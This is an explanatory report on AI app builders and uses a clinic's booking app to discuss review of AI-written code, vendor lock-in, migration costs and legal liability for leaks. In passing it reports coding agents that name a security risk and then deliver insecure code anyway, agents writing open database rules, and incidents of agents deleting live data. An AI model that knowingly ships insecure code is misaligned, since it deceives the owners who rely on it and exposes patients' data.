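At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers merged AI-written changes as often as comparable human-written ones. By the end of the study, when AI was writing most pull requests, they merged about 85% of all pull requests. But merge rates also depend on how strict the reviewers are, and the company had handed much of the reviewing to AI. In an app builder, often nobody acts as maintainer, and a change that works in the preview can go straight online.

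### Ways to restore review

Since few people will read all of an app's code, reviewers have to concentrate on the parts that could do the most harm. A paper by He and colleagues recommends deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, and keeping track of the code that people no longer read. The amount of checking should depend on how sensitive the app's data is and what the app or its agent can change. OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard, a list of security requirements for web applications, takes a similar approach, with three levels and a higher one for apps with more at stake.

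For the clinic, a developer could read only the login code, the server's permission checks and the database rules. If these came to 1,000 lines, reading them would take two and a half hours instead of 21 at the assumed speed. The developer might still miss a flaw in the skipped files, so the clinic should also test the app by trying to do things a patient shouldn't be able to do.

Some companies require a second person to approve every change to production. This can stop a mistake the first person missed, but only if the second person examines the change. At He and colleagues' company, most human reviews ended without a written comment, and some of those reviewers may have approved the change with barely a look at it. A useful rule would have the second person record what they checked, such as "I logged in as a patient and could not open another patient's booking." A colleague who can't program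 can do that test.

AI reviewers don't tire, and in Anthropic's experiment auto mode blocked dangerous commands at the same rate however long the session lasted. Developers already use AI heavily in review, but mostly as an aid. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand changes or guide their review, while 13% to 23% let it comment without human involvement. It also found that 89% checked whether AI comments were valid, which the clinic's manager can't do.

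An AI reviewer should also be able to stop a release, because agents sometimes name a risk and deliver the insecure code anyway. He and colleagues note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate automated reviewers, so sensitive apps should have a human review as well as an AI one.

A company also needs an inventory of its AI-built apps, because it can't review an app it doesn't know about. For each app, the inventory should record the owner, the data it holds, its connectors and the date of its last check. Employees may not report every app, so the company should check the inventory against its records of connected services.

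Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which test the people responsible for a piece of work as well as the code. An independent auditor asks them to explain the work without AI help, and if they can't, work stops until they can. The proposal is meant for companies that develop advanced AI, and the paper reports no trial of it. A much simpler version could suit a clinic. Before launch, someone could ask the manager to say who can read the patients table and to give evidence other than the AI's assurance.

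Official rules give little guidance on how well a reviewer must understand a system. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires the people who oversee high-risk AI systems to be able to understand them, but doesn't specify how well. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's procedures for managing AI, but not how well its staff understand the systems. Neither sets out how to check an application that an AI wrote, such as a clinic's booking app.

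### A checklist for three apps

This checklist applies these ideas to three apps of increasing risk. The divisions are a matter of judgement, since no experiment has compared these three ways of reviewing apps.

| Check | Public page for a street party | Internal list of customers | Clinic booking app |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is at stake | No personal data and no connectors | Names and phone numbers | Health data; the app can change records and send messages |
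| Using the app | Try every page and button | Also try it logged out and from an account that should have no access | Also have a tester send altered requests that the app's pages don't offer |
| Reading the code | Not needed | A developer reads the login code, permission checks and database rules | The developer also reads the connector code and every migration |
| Agent's actions | Automated check | A person approves any plan that changes the database | The agent cannot change production; a second person approves each release |
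| AI review | Optional | Before launch | Before each release, with a specialist to judge the findings |
| Inventory | Name of the owner | Owner, data and connectors | The same, with a fixed date for the next full review |

A single request can move an app into a higher category. The street party page needs the checks in the middle column once it collects guests' phone numbers, and those in the last column if it collects information about their medical conditions. The owner should repeat the assessment whenever the app gains a new kind of data, a connector or a new group of users.

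The last column requires a developer and a security specialist, whom a small clinic may not be able to afford. In that case, the manager could use the app builder to try out ideas with invented patients, and take real bookings through an established service that has had a professional security review.

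## How hard is it to leave the platform?

If the clinic moves its bookings to another service, it first has to get its patient records off the old platform. Vendor lock-in affects some parts of an app much more than others. Lovable's claim that its platform is "intentionally built so that you are never locked in" is largely true of the source code, but the clinic needs seven other things to keep its app running.

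| Layer | In the clinic's app | Does a copy of the code include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Pages, forms and server code | Yes |
| Data | Bookings and patient records | No, only the structure of the tables |
| User accounts and passwords | Patients' logins | No |
| Stored files | Referral letters | No |
| Background jobs | Daily text reminders | Often the instructions, but not the running schedule |
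| Secrets | Keys for the text-message and calendar services | No |
| Web address | The address printed on appointment cards | No |
| The agent's record | The chat in which the manager explained why patients can't cancel on the day | No |

### Why a copy of the code is not a copy of the service

Suppose the manager copies the code from Lovable to GitHub, and a developer puts it online with another hosting company. The site opens, patients log in and their bookings appear. The app seems to have moved, but its settings still include a line like this:

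```
SUPABASE_URL=https://clinic-old.supabase.co
```

This line gives the address of the app's database, which Lovable runs. If the clinic deletes the Lovable project, the app on the new host will stop working. Lovable says its connectors and AI features also keep running through its service until someone replaces them, and that some continue to use the customer's credits.

The developer could enter the address of a new database instead. The copied code includes the app's migrations, which recreate the appointments table with its columns and access rules, but the table will be empty.

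### What three platforms let customers take

The table compares Lovable, Replit and Base44. The Replit column draws on Replit's *Manually copy a project to another workspace*, a guide for customers moving between Replit accounts. Much of what the guide lists as staying behind would also stay behind when a customer leaves Replit altogether. The Base44 column draws partly on Dreamlit (2026). Dreamlit is a company that offers free export tools and sells an email product that works with the exported data.

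| | Lovable, December 2026 | Replit, September 2026 | Base44, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | GitHub, GitLab or Bitbucket on every plan; zip file on paid plans | GitHub; zip file unless an administrator has banned it | GitHub or zip file, on the Builder plan and above |
| Database | One complete backup file, at most once every 24 hours | Complete copy made with standard PostgreSQL tools | One table at a time, as CSV files |
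| Where the database can go | Supabase; anything else needs new code | Another PostgreSQL host | MongoDB, with an outside tool |
| Passwords | In the backup file, in scrambled form | In the copy, if the app keeps them in its own database | No automatic transfer |
| What the owner must replace | Connectors and AI features | Connectors | Server functions, login and other calls to Base44 |

Lovable's databases use PostgreSQL, open-source software that many hosting companies support, so they are fairly easy to move. But Lovable apps also rely on Supabase for login, file storage and some server code, and they would lose these if only the database were moved. Apps created since 13 May 2026 also need a host that can run server code, while older ones work on simpler hosts that only serve files.

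Base44 is the hardest of the three to leave. Its apps connect to their database and login system through the company's SDK, a library of ready-made code. According to Base44's *Using GitHub*, even running an exported app on a developer's own computer involves installing a Base44 program and logging in. Base44 has an "eject" command, but it creates a second Base44 project with an empty database. Moving an app to Base44 is easier, since the company invites customers of other platforms to bring "your actual data, schema, and frontend code".

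Owning the code doesn't solve this problem. Lovable's *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on 28 August, give customers ownership of the apps they build and the code the AI writes for them. Base44's *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on 22 June, do much the same, but Base44 keeps ownership of its software development kit (SDK). A customer can therefore own all the code Base44's agent wrote and still be unable to run the app without Base44.

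These conditions change quickly, so an owner should check the current rules before planning a move. In May 2026, Lovable's guide said customers couldn't export passwords and had to download each table separately. By December, the export covered the whole database, including the scrambled passwords.

### Moving a booking app with 2,000 users

Suppose 2,000 patients log in to the clinic's app with passwords. The app runs on Lovable's built-in database, sends text reminders and adds bookings to a calendar. The clinic hires a developer who knows web apps but hasn't seen this one, and moves the app to its own Supabase account and an ordinary web host. The tasks largely follow Lovable's guide, and the hours are assumptions.

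| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Copy the code, run it on the developer's computer and list every service it uses | 2–6 |
| Set up the new web host | 2–5 |
| Create the new database, restore the data and test the access rules | 4–10 |
| Set up login and check that old accounts work | 2–6 |
| Copy the referral letters | 1–3 |
| Enter the secrets again and replace the text-message and calendar connectors | 4–16 |
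| Recreate the reminder schedule | 1–4 |
| Test the whole app at a temporary address | 4–10 |
| Pause bookings, copy the latest data and switch the web address | 2–5 |
| Set up backups and monitoring | 3–8 |
| Total | 25–73 |

At an assumed $100 an hour, the move would cost $2,500 to $7,300. The estimate for the connectors has the widest range because the work depends on how much of the app uses them.

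The final switch needs the most care. If the developer copies the database at 18:00 and the old app keeps taking bookings, a patient who books at 18:30 will exist only in the old database. The new app will then offer the same appointment to someone else. Lovable advises pausing all changes before the final export. Since it allows only one export every 24 hours, the clinic should make its trial export at least a day before the final one.

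After the move, the developer has to turn off the old app's reminder schedule. Lovable continues to serve the last published version at the app's lovable.app address, so a patient with an old bookmark could book into a database that nobody checks. The clinic has to unpublish the old app to prevent this.

### If the passwords stay behind

A login system normally stores a hash of each password, a scrambled form that can be used to check the password but doesn't reveal it. Lovable's export includes the hashes, so patients can keep their passwords, although everyone has to log in again. Without the hashes, all 2,000 patients would need to choose a new password.

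If 5% to 20% of the patients needed help from the clinic, and each call took ten minutes, the staff would spend 17 to 67 hours on the phone, about as long as the whole technical move. Patients who had changed their email address couldn't use a reset link, so staff would have to confirm their identity some other way. Some patients would also ignore a mass email asking them to reset their password, because such emails look like phishing.

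Other login services restrict password exports too. Auth0, which runs login systems for other companies' apps, releases password hashes only through a support ticket, according to its *Export Data*. Jesus_Santin, a user on the forum of the database company MongoDB, was trying to leave a login service that MongoDB was discontinuing. He could retrieve his list of users but not their passwords.

A developer can sometimes avoid a mass password reset by checking each patient's first login against the old system and saving a new hash of the password. This works only while the old system is still running. Patients who sign in with Google don't need a new password, because Google checks their identity.

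### How dependence turns into harm

Lock-in does no harm while the platform is good and affordable. If the platform gets worse or raises its prices, the owner may have to accept the change or pay for a hurried move.

Prices are the most likely thing to change. If leaving costs the clinic $2,500 to $7,300 and the manager spreads that over two years, the platform could charge about $104 to $304 a month more than a comparable service before moving became cheaper. Base44's terms let the company change its fees and the number of credits each action uses. Customers learn the cost of an action only after taking it.

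Usage charges can also rise while list prices stay the same. The Register reported that Jason Lemkin wrote on 17 July 2025 that he had spent $607.70 on Replit in three and a half days, on top of his $25 monthly plan. That is about $174 a day, or $5,200 over a 30-day month. After a day that cost more than $200, he predicted a bill of $8,000 a month.

Lemkin added that he was "locked in" and "not even mad about it", probably meaning that he was absorbed in the work. He was also building an app, which usually takes far more of an agent's time than running one. His bill shows how quickly usage charges can grow, but he may still have been able to leave.

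Platforms also change their features and suppliers. Replit no longer lets owners return a published app directly to an earlier version, so they have to roll back the project and publish it again. Replit's *Database Upgrade* describes how the company automatically moves development databases from an outside supplier, Neon, to its own service. In June 2026 Base44 began using its own AI model, according to Shopifreaks' *Base44 launches proprietary LLM Base 1 trained on its own user data* (2026). These changes didn't necessarily make the service worse, but customers didn't choose them.

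A platform can also close a service. Lovable promises in its terms to give reasonable notice "where practicable" before it discontinues a service, while Base44's terms allow it to discontinue one without notice. A company that runs out of money may be unable to keep even a firm promise. Builder.ai, a London company that sold AI-assisted app development and had Microsoft among its investors, entered insolvency proceedings in May 2025. An owner who waits for bad news before exporting an application may be too late, because the export button stops working once nobody pays for the servers behind it.

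A new owner may change the product or the terms. SpaceX bought Cursor, the coding tool that PocketOS used, and had renamed it Grok Build by December 2026, according to the trade site DevOps.com. The Grok chatbot's app builder is a different product with the same name. Cursor's users usually control their own code and hosting, so a change of owner puts them at less risk than an app builder's customers. Lovable's terms let it transfer customers' contracts to another company without the customers' consent.

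### Does AI make moving cheap?

An agent that can build an app in a weekend can presumably rebuild it on another platform. Replit can import a Lovable project's code, design and table structure, and suggests using its agent to rebuild missing functions. An agent could also replace the calls to Base44's SDK, which might save a developer days of work.

But the agent mainly helps with the code, which is already the easiest part to copy. Replit's importer leaves out the database records and the secrets. An agent can't recover passwords that the old platform won't release, or keep an address that belongs to the platform. It can write a new login system, but the 2,000 patients still have to switch to it.

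A rewrite also brings back risks that the clinic may have dealt with in the old app. The agent may leave out a permission check that someone added after a complaint, especially if the reason for it is recorded only in the old chat. Moving live systems is also risky, as Grigorev's accident showed.

The most optimistic time estimates come from companies that offer migration tools. Andrew Kim, a co-founder of Dreamlit, says his company's Lovable exporter often finishes small projects in a few minutes. According to his *Lovable Cloud to Supabase* (2026), the tool copies the tables, accounts and files, but not the secrets, login settings or server functions. Replit expects its final switch to take about an hour, with the app offline for 15 to 60 minutes. These estimates cover only some of the tasks included in the 25 to 73 hours above, so the figures are compatible.

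Neither company reports how long a sample of complete migrations took or how many failed. A better test would have developers move the same apps with and without an agent, and count the hours until each new version passed the same functional and security checks. The test should include apps that their owners can't explain, since those owners have the most reason to rely on an agent.

### What the EU Data Act requires

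The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives customers a right to switch between "data processing services". The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2025) explains that providers must remove contractual and technical barriers, transfer data securely, and accept a notice period of no more than two months. The rules cover existing contracts and apply to companies outside the EU that serve customers there.

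From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge customers for switching. Until then, they may charge no more than the switch costs them. The ban doesn't cover the customer's own expenses, so the clinic would still have to pay its developer.

The Act doesn't name AI app builders, but it probably covers the main ones. It applies to services that provide on-demand access to shared computing resources. Greenberg Traurig's *Cloud Switching Under the EU Data Act* says that these include rented infrastructure, development platforms and online software. An AI app builder that hosts its customers' apps and databases offers elements of all three. Upsun's *EU Data Act Addendum* applies the rules to an application-hosting platform, and GitLab's *EU Data Act Supplemental Terms* cover a service for storing and developing code. But these contracts don't settle how the law treats Lovable or Base44.

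As of 30 November 2026, Lovable's *Legal Terms & Policies* listed an addendum for the EU's rules on financial firms' technology but none for the EU's Data Act. Lovable could have put its switching terms in another contract, so the missing addendum doesn't show that Lovable breaks the law. Base44's terms are harder to reconcile with the Act, because they let the company delete a customer's data at any time after the subscription ends, while the Act gives customers at least 30 days to retrieve their data after a switch. An EU customer could probably rely on the Act instead of Base44's terms.

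Annual plans are less certain. Lovable and Base44 offer them and generally don't refund fees. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, argues that compensation for ending a contract early is not a switching charge, though national contract law may still limit it. If that is right, a clinic could leave halfway through the year but might not get the remaining fees back.

The Act could also help customers recover the agent's record. It covers data generated by a customer's use of the service, unless the data includes the provider's trade secrets or other protected material. A customer could argue that this data includes the chat in which the agent and the manager designed the app. The law firm Faegre Drinker notes that a platform that breaks the rules could be fined up to €20 million where personal data is involved.

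### Preparing to leave

Owners can make a later move easier before anything goes wrong.

| Control | What it keeps available | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Own code repository | Source code and its later history | The running service |
| Own database account | Data, user accounts and, with Supabase, stored files | Secrets and the platform's connectors |
| Own web domain | The address that users know | Everything behind it |
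| Regular exports | Data up to the last export | Later changes, and files unless the owner copies them separately |
| Trial move | A tested set of instructions | Changes to the app after the trial |

A code repository is cheap and easy to set up, but owners should connect it early, because once a Base44 app is linked to GitHub, its owner can no longer return to versions from before the link. The owner can also ask the agent to record important decisions in a file in the repository. That file will remain available if the chat doesn't, but it won't by itself make the code understandable to someone who can't program.

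Owning the database account is the most valuable control because it covers the layers that are hardest to replace. If the clinic connects its own Supabase account when it starts the project, the patient records and logins stay in that account when the clinic leaves Lovable. But the clinic then has to manage the database's backups and access rules itself. Kim also notes that some Lovable features, such as setting up login through the chat, don't work with an outside account.

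A web domain of its own costs little and lets the clinic keep the same address if it leaves the platform, so it doesn't have to reprint its appointment cards. In its terms, Lovable reserves the right to take back a lovable.app address, normally with seven days' notice, and recommends a custom domain for important apps.

Regular exports help only if the owner downloads them. Lovable saves them in the project's own storage, and removing the database from the project makes them inaccessible. According to Kim, the export works only for databases up to 15 gigabytes, which is ample for most small clinics. Kim's own export tool can also run on the owner's computer, which keeps patient records off Dreamlit's servers.

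A full trial move would cover the first eight tasks in the example and take 20 to 60 hours, which may be too much for a small clinic. But in a few hours, a developer could restore the latest export to a test project and log in with a test patient's account. This would show whether the passwords work outside the platform and how long the clinic would have to stop taking bookings during a real move.

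## Who answers for an AI-built app that leaks or fails?

Suppose a stranger finds that anyone can read the records in the clinic's booking app. Six parties contributed to the exposure or were harmed by it, but none controlled everything that led to it.

| Party | What it controls | What it can know |
|---|---|---|
| The manager who made the app | The request, the data the form collects, the decision to publish | Which data is private, but usually not whether the access rules work |
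| The clinic, as employer | Which tools staff may use, and whether to pay for a review | That the app exists, if staff report it |
| AI app builder | The agent, the default settings, the checks before publishing and often the hosting | That a table is open to everyone, but not always whether the owner meant it to be |
| Model supplier | How the model generally behaves | How often its models write insecure code in tests, but not usually what this app stores |
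| Database or hosting provider | Default permissions and backups | The settings of each table, but not their purpose |
| Patients | What they type into the form | Almost nothing about where it goes |

The patients suffer most from a leak and can do least to prevent it. They also never agreed to the platform's terms, which divide the costs between the platform and its customer.

### The platforms' position

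The major platforms hold that customers decide what to publish and must therefore secure it. Lovable took this view when it formally disputed CVE-2025-48757, the catalogue entry on weak database rules in apps built with Lovable. It argued that each customer "accepts a responsibility over protecting the data of their application", in a statement reproduced by Intruder. The entry is still tagged as disputed, but the tag has no legal effect because a CVE entry doesn't determine who pays for a flaw.

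Lovable tells customers in its current security documentation, "You are still responsible for your app's security." KIberblick reports that when Handelsblatt confronted the company with Crissy Field's findings on exposed apps, Lovable called the problem industry-wide.

Other companies divide responsibility similarly. Under Replit's *Shared responsibility model*, the company is responsible for its agent, platform and infrastructure, while the customer owns and is responsible for the generated code. Customers must also lead the response to any incident that starts in their app. Bubble's *Security dashboard*, a guide from an older no-code app builder, also leaves developers responsible for checking that their apps are secure.

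The best argument for this division is that the platform, like a scanner, often can't tell which data the owner means to publish. Replit similarly says of repairs that the customer is "the only one who knows what 'fixed' means in your context". There is also a historical argument. Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, notes that the law has traditionally held online services liable for their security, rather than the makers of the tools used to build them.

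But this model comes from cloud computing, where the customer is typically a company with engineers. The clinic's manager can't follow Replit's advice to customers to read what the agent wrote, "especially around authentication, data handling, and anything that crosses a trust boundary".

### The case for holding the platform responsible

The opposing argument is that responsibility should follow ability. It depends on four claims, and some are stronger than others.

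One argument for holding the platform responsible is that it made the decisions that exposed the data. This is often true, because the platform's agent writes the access rules and the platform chooses the default settings. KIberblick's *Grok Build* (2026) describes a study by the security firm Claroc of 37,571 apps published with Grok, of which 94.7% opened without a login. Most were harmless, such as games and calculators, but Claroc rated about 2% as serious or critical exposures. When Claroc published an app from its own paid account, "Anyone with the link" was already selected. Employees of X and of Grok's developer had made 24 of the exposed apps, which suggests that even people who work in the industry can overlook a poor default.

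The customer makes some of the decisions, though. Nobody at the platform told the clinic to ask patients why they were coming.

Another claim is that platforms knowingly sell to people who can't check the result, and the companies' own statements support it. In April 2025, according to Semafor, Lovable told users that a site built with its service was "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", and promised to help them "even if you don't know anything about security". In the same thread, it recommended a human security review for sensitive data. Lovable (2026) acknowledged in June that too many builders lack the expertise or patience to deal with security. Masad, Replit's chief executive, told Semafor, "We can't expect novice developers to audit low-level security configs."

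Deng and colleagues describe how non-experts can publish an app without anyone auditing the agent's security decisions. One live app in their study belonged to a healthcare provider and exposed a large amount of customer information. A second flaw would have let an attacker take full control of the app's server.

Another argument is that the platform can prevent many leaks more cheaply than its customers can. Before an app goes online, Lovable's automatic checks now look for tables without row-level security and for rules that give everyone access. If they find a critical problem in an app that uses Lovable's built-in backend, the customer can still publish it. Administrators can block this, but the block is on by default only in new Enterprise workspaces. Large companies, which are likely to have security staff, therefore get the stricter default, while the clinic's manager can publish despite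 the warning.

More thorough scans read the code for faults such as missing permission checks, but they run mainly when someone starts them or, on Enterprise plans, on a schedule. Running them for everyone would use more of the platform's computing time, and blocking every open table would annoy owners of shops and blogs. Obvious mistakes are therefore easier to prevent than faults that depend on what the owner wants.

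The last claim, that whoever can prevent harm at the lowest cost should bear responsibility for it, is a moral one. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made a similar principle central to the economic study of accident law. Even if responsibility belonged instead to whoever chose to take the risk, the case against the clinic would be weak, because its manager hardly chose a risk that the preview hid and the platform's advertising played down.

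The argument therefore justifies holding platforms responsible for their defaults, the access rules their agents wrote, and the dangers they detected but didn't explain, though not for everything a customer does with an app.

### An expert who overrides a warning

Suppose a database engineer builds the clinic's app on the same platform. Before publishing, the engineer sees a warning that anyone on the internet can read the patients table. The engineer understands the warning and plans to fix the table next week, but publishes anyway. A stranger then copies the records.

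If responsibility depends on the ability to prevent harm, most of it now belongs to the engineer and the clinic, because the platform found the danger, explained it and offered a fix. The platform may keep a small share because it could have refused to publish the app.

The result changes if the clinic's manager gets the same warning worded as "permissive RLS policy detected". The manager also clicks "publish anyway", but without learning that strangers can read the records. Clicking past a warning shifts responsibility to a person only if they could understand the consequence and do something about it.

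Platforms can't easily test each customer's expertise, and customers' own assessments would be unreliable. Platforms could instead base the rule on the data an app holds. An app that appears to hold medical details would stay offline until its owner made the database table private or confirmed, in plain words, that the public should see those details. This would delay the engineer by a few minutes and might prevent a serious leak from the manager's app.

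The platform can also act after publication. Lovable's terms let the company suspend a customer's access to the service immediately when it must do so to address a security risk, and remove sensitive data the customer wasn't allowed to upload. These powers make it harder to argue that a known exposure is solely the customer's concern. But taking the clinic's app offline would stop patients from booking, and an automatic check can be wrong. Closing the exposed table and alerting the owner would usually do less harm than suspending the whole app.

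### The clinic's leak under European data protection law

Both the clinic and the platform already have duties under European law. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller is an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor is one that handles the data on the controller's behalf. The clinic is the controller of its patients' records. Lovable's *Data Processing Agreement*, dated June 2025, makes Lovable the processor.

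If a receptionist built the app without asking, the clinic would normally still be the controller, because the app served the clinic's purposes. The clinic can't report a leak in an app it doesn't know about, but a regulator could ask why staff were able to put patient records in it.

Controllers and processors must both provide security that suits the risk. The controller must also choose processors that offer sufficient guarantees. The agreement bars customers from uploading health data unless Lovable has consented in writing, so a clinic that never asked for consent would struggle to show that it had chosen a suitable processor.

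The agreement is less clear about ordinary customer records, which almost any booking app holds. It describes personal data about an app's end users as "neither required nor expected" in normal use, but an annex lists end users among the people whose data Lovable will process.

After a leak, the controller must notify the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* describes an exception for breaches unlikely to put people at risk, but a breach that exposes medical records to strangers would rarely qualify. If a researcher's report convinces the clinic at noon on Monday that records have leaked, the clinic has until noon on Thursday to notify the authority. It must also tell the patients if the risk to them is high, as it probably is here.

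The clinic may hear of a leak late if the platform discovers it first. Lovable promises notice within 72 hours of *confirming* a legally reportable breach. European regulators' guidance generally treats a controller (here, the clinic) as aware of a breach once its processor (Lovable) has informed it, so the clinic's own 72-hour reporting period can start after Lovable's ends. Up to 144 hours could pass between Lovable's confirmation and the clinic's report, plus the time Lovable took to confirm the breach. The GDPR requires a processor to notify the controller without undue delay after becoming aware of a breach, so meeting the contractual deadline may not always satisfy the law.

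Lovable also defines a breach as a failure of its own security. It could argue that an open patients table is the customer's configuration, which the agreement makes the customer's responsibility. The clinic could reply that Lovable's agent wrote the configuration. Either way, the clinic has to notify the authority, because the GDPR's definition of a breach doesn't depend on whose security failed.

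The European Commission has proposed extending the reporting deadline to 96 hours and focusing on higher-risk breaches, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but this does not change the law. Under the proposal, the clinic would probably still have to report leaked medical records, but would have an extra day to do so.

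### Who compensates the patients?

Patients can claim compensation under the GDPR from the clinic, the platform or both. A processor is liable only if it broke its own duties or ignored the controller's lawful instructions. If both organisations are responsible for the damage, a patient can recover the full amount from either, and that organisation can then seek a contribution from the other.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a well-founded fear that leaked data will be misused can count as damage. In a 2024 case over a Facebook leak, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 could be appropriate compensation for loss of control over data alone. At that rate, claims from all 2,000 of the clinic's patients would come to €200,000. Most people affected by a leak never sue, but courts could award more for leaked medical records.

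The law is unsettled on whether an app builder can be a controller of the data in its customers' apps. Lovable's terms let it use customer data for its own purposes, including training AI models, unless the customer objects. But its data processing agreement limits it to the customer's instructions and takes precedence where it conflicts with the terms. In *Russmedia* (2025), the Court of Justice treated an online marketplace as a controller of personal data in a user's advertisement, partly because its terms let it exploit users' content for its own purposes. Patients' lawyers would have reason to cite the ruling, though it may not carry over because an app builder doesn't publish advertisements.

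### Product security and product liability

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. Most of the Act's other duties, including secure default settings, apply from December 2027.

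The clinic's app probably falls outside the Act, because patients use it as a website. Online services are generally covered only when an installed program or a device needs them to work. If the clinic offered the app as a download, the clinic might count as its manufacturer, even though an agent wrote all the code. Even then, the duty to report exploited vulnerabilities would not apply to an open database table that only a researcher had found, since no attacker had used it.

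The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. People harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. They can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the loss of data not used for professional purposes, but not for a loss of privacy alone.

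A patient whose records leaked would therefore usually need to rely on the GDPR. The directive would matter more if, for example, the app dropped an urgent appointment and the patient's condition worsened. The clinic might then count as the manufacturer because it had the app made, and the platform might be liable for a defective component. Neither could use its contract with the other to avoid liability to the patient. It is unclear how the directive's starting date applies to an app launched in November 2026 that an agent has rewritten several times since.

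### The position in the United States

American law has no general equivalent of the GDPR. The main federal law for a clinic is HIPAA, which protects health records and requires a covered clinic to sign a special agreement with any company that stores patient records for it. Lovable's terms prohibit such records unless the customer's plan or a separate agreement permits them, so a manager who enters patients' details without first making these arrangements may put the clinic in breach of both HIPAA and the contract.

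The clinic would have to notify patients of a leak without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering it. With 2,000 patients affected, it would also have to notify the federal health department. If more than 500 of those patients live in one state, it would have to notify the news media there too. State laws can set shorter deadlines.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead customers about security. In 2025 it finalised an order against the web hosting company GoDaddy, which it had accused of neglecting basic protections and misrepresenting its security. Because that case concerned GoDaddy's own systems, it is a closer precedent for a platform flaw, such as Base44's login bypass, than for a bad rule in one customer's database. A promise that apps are almost guaranteed to be secure could still interest a regulator if customers relied on it.

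As of early December 2026, no court is known to have decided whether an AI app builder must pay for a leak caused by access rules its agent wrote, or whether responsibility shifts to a user who clicks "publish anyway" without understanding the warning. The dispute between PocketOS and Railway raised similar questions about deleted data.

### What contracts and insurance pay for

Lovable's terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the 12 months before the claim. If the clinic pays $25 a month, it can recover at most $300. For a customer who has paid nothing, the limit is zero unless the law overrides it.

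The customer's promises to Lovable have no matching limit. A customer who uploads prohibited health data must cover claims against Lovable that arise from it. If patients won €200,000 from Lovable, it could try to recover the money from the clinic. A court might refuse to enforce some of these terms, especially if Lovable's own breach of the law had caused the leak, but the clinic would have to pay lawyers to contest them.

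Lovable's data processing agreement makes the company fully liable to the customer when a supplier, such as a hosting company, fails in its data protection duties, but the same limit of 12 months' fees applies. The agreement lists continuous backups among Lovable's security measures, yet makes the customer responsible for backing up personal data. After a breach, Lovable provides up to eight hours of individual help for free and can charge for any more.

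Insurance is starting to become available to the platforms. Stan (2026) reports in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* that Lovable was the first coding agent platform certified under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents whose certification comes with underwriting from the Lloyd's insurance market. Stan says the certification is aimed at corporate purchasing departments. It may reassure a large customer about Lovable's agent, but it doesn't insure the clinic or certify its app.

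The clinic would need its own cyber policy, which typically pays for investigating a leak, notifying patients and defending claims. Such a policy depends on the clinic answering the insurer's security questions accurately. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked an American court to cancel a customer's cyber policy, saying the customer had misdescribed its login protections, and the two sides agreed to cancel it. A clinic could face a similar dispute if it said a professional reviews all its software but forgot the app its manager built. Some American insurers use standard wording, available since January 2026, that excludes claims involving generative AI from general liability policies.

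Before entering any patient's details, the clinic should get the platform's written consent to store health data and ask its insurer whether the policy covers AI-built software. It should also try to negotiate a definition of "breach" that covers leaks caused by access rules the agent wrote, and a liability limit closer to the cost of a leak, though a small clinic on a standard plan has little bargaining power. If the platform refuses, the clinic can still use it for pages that hold no patient data.
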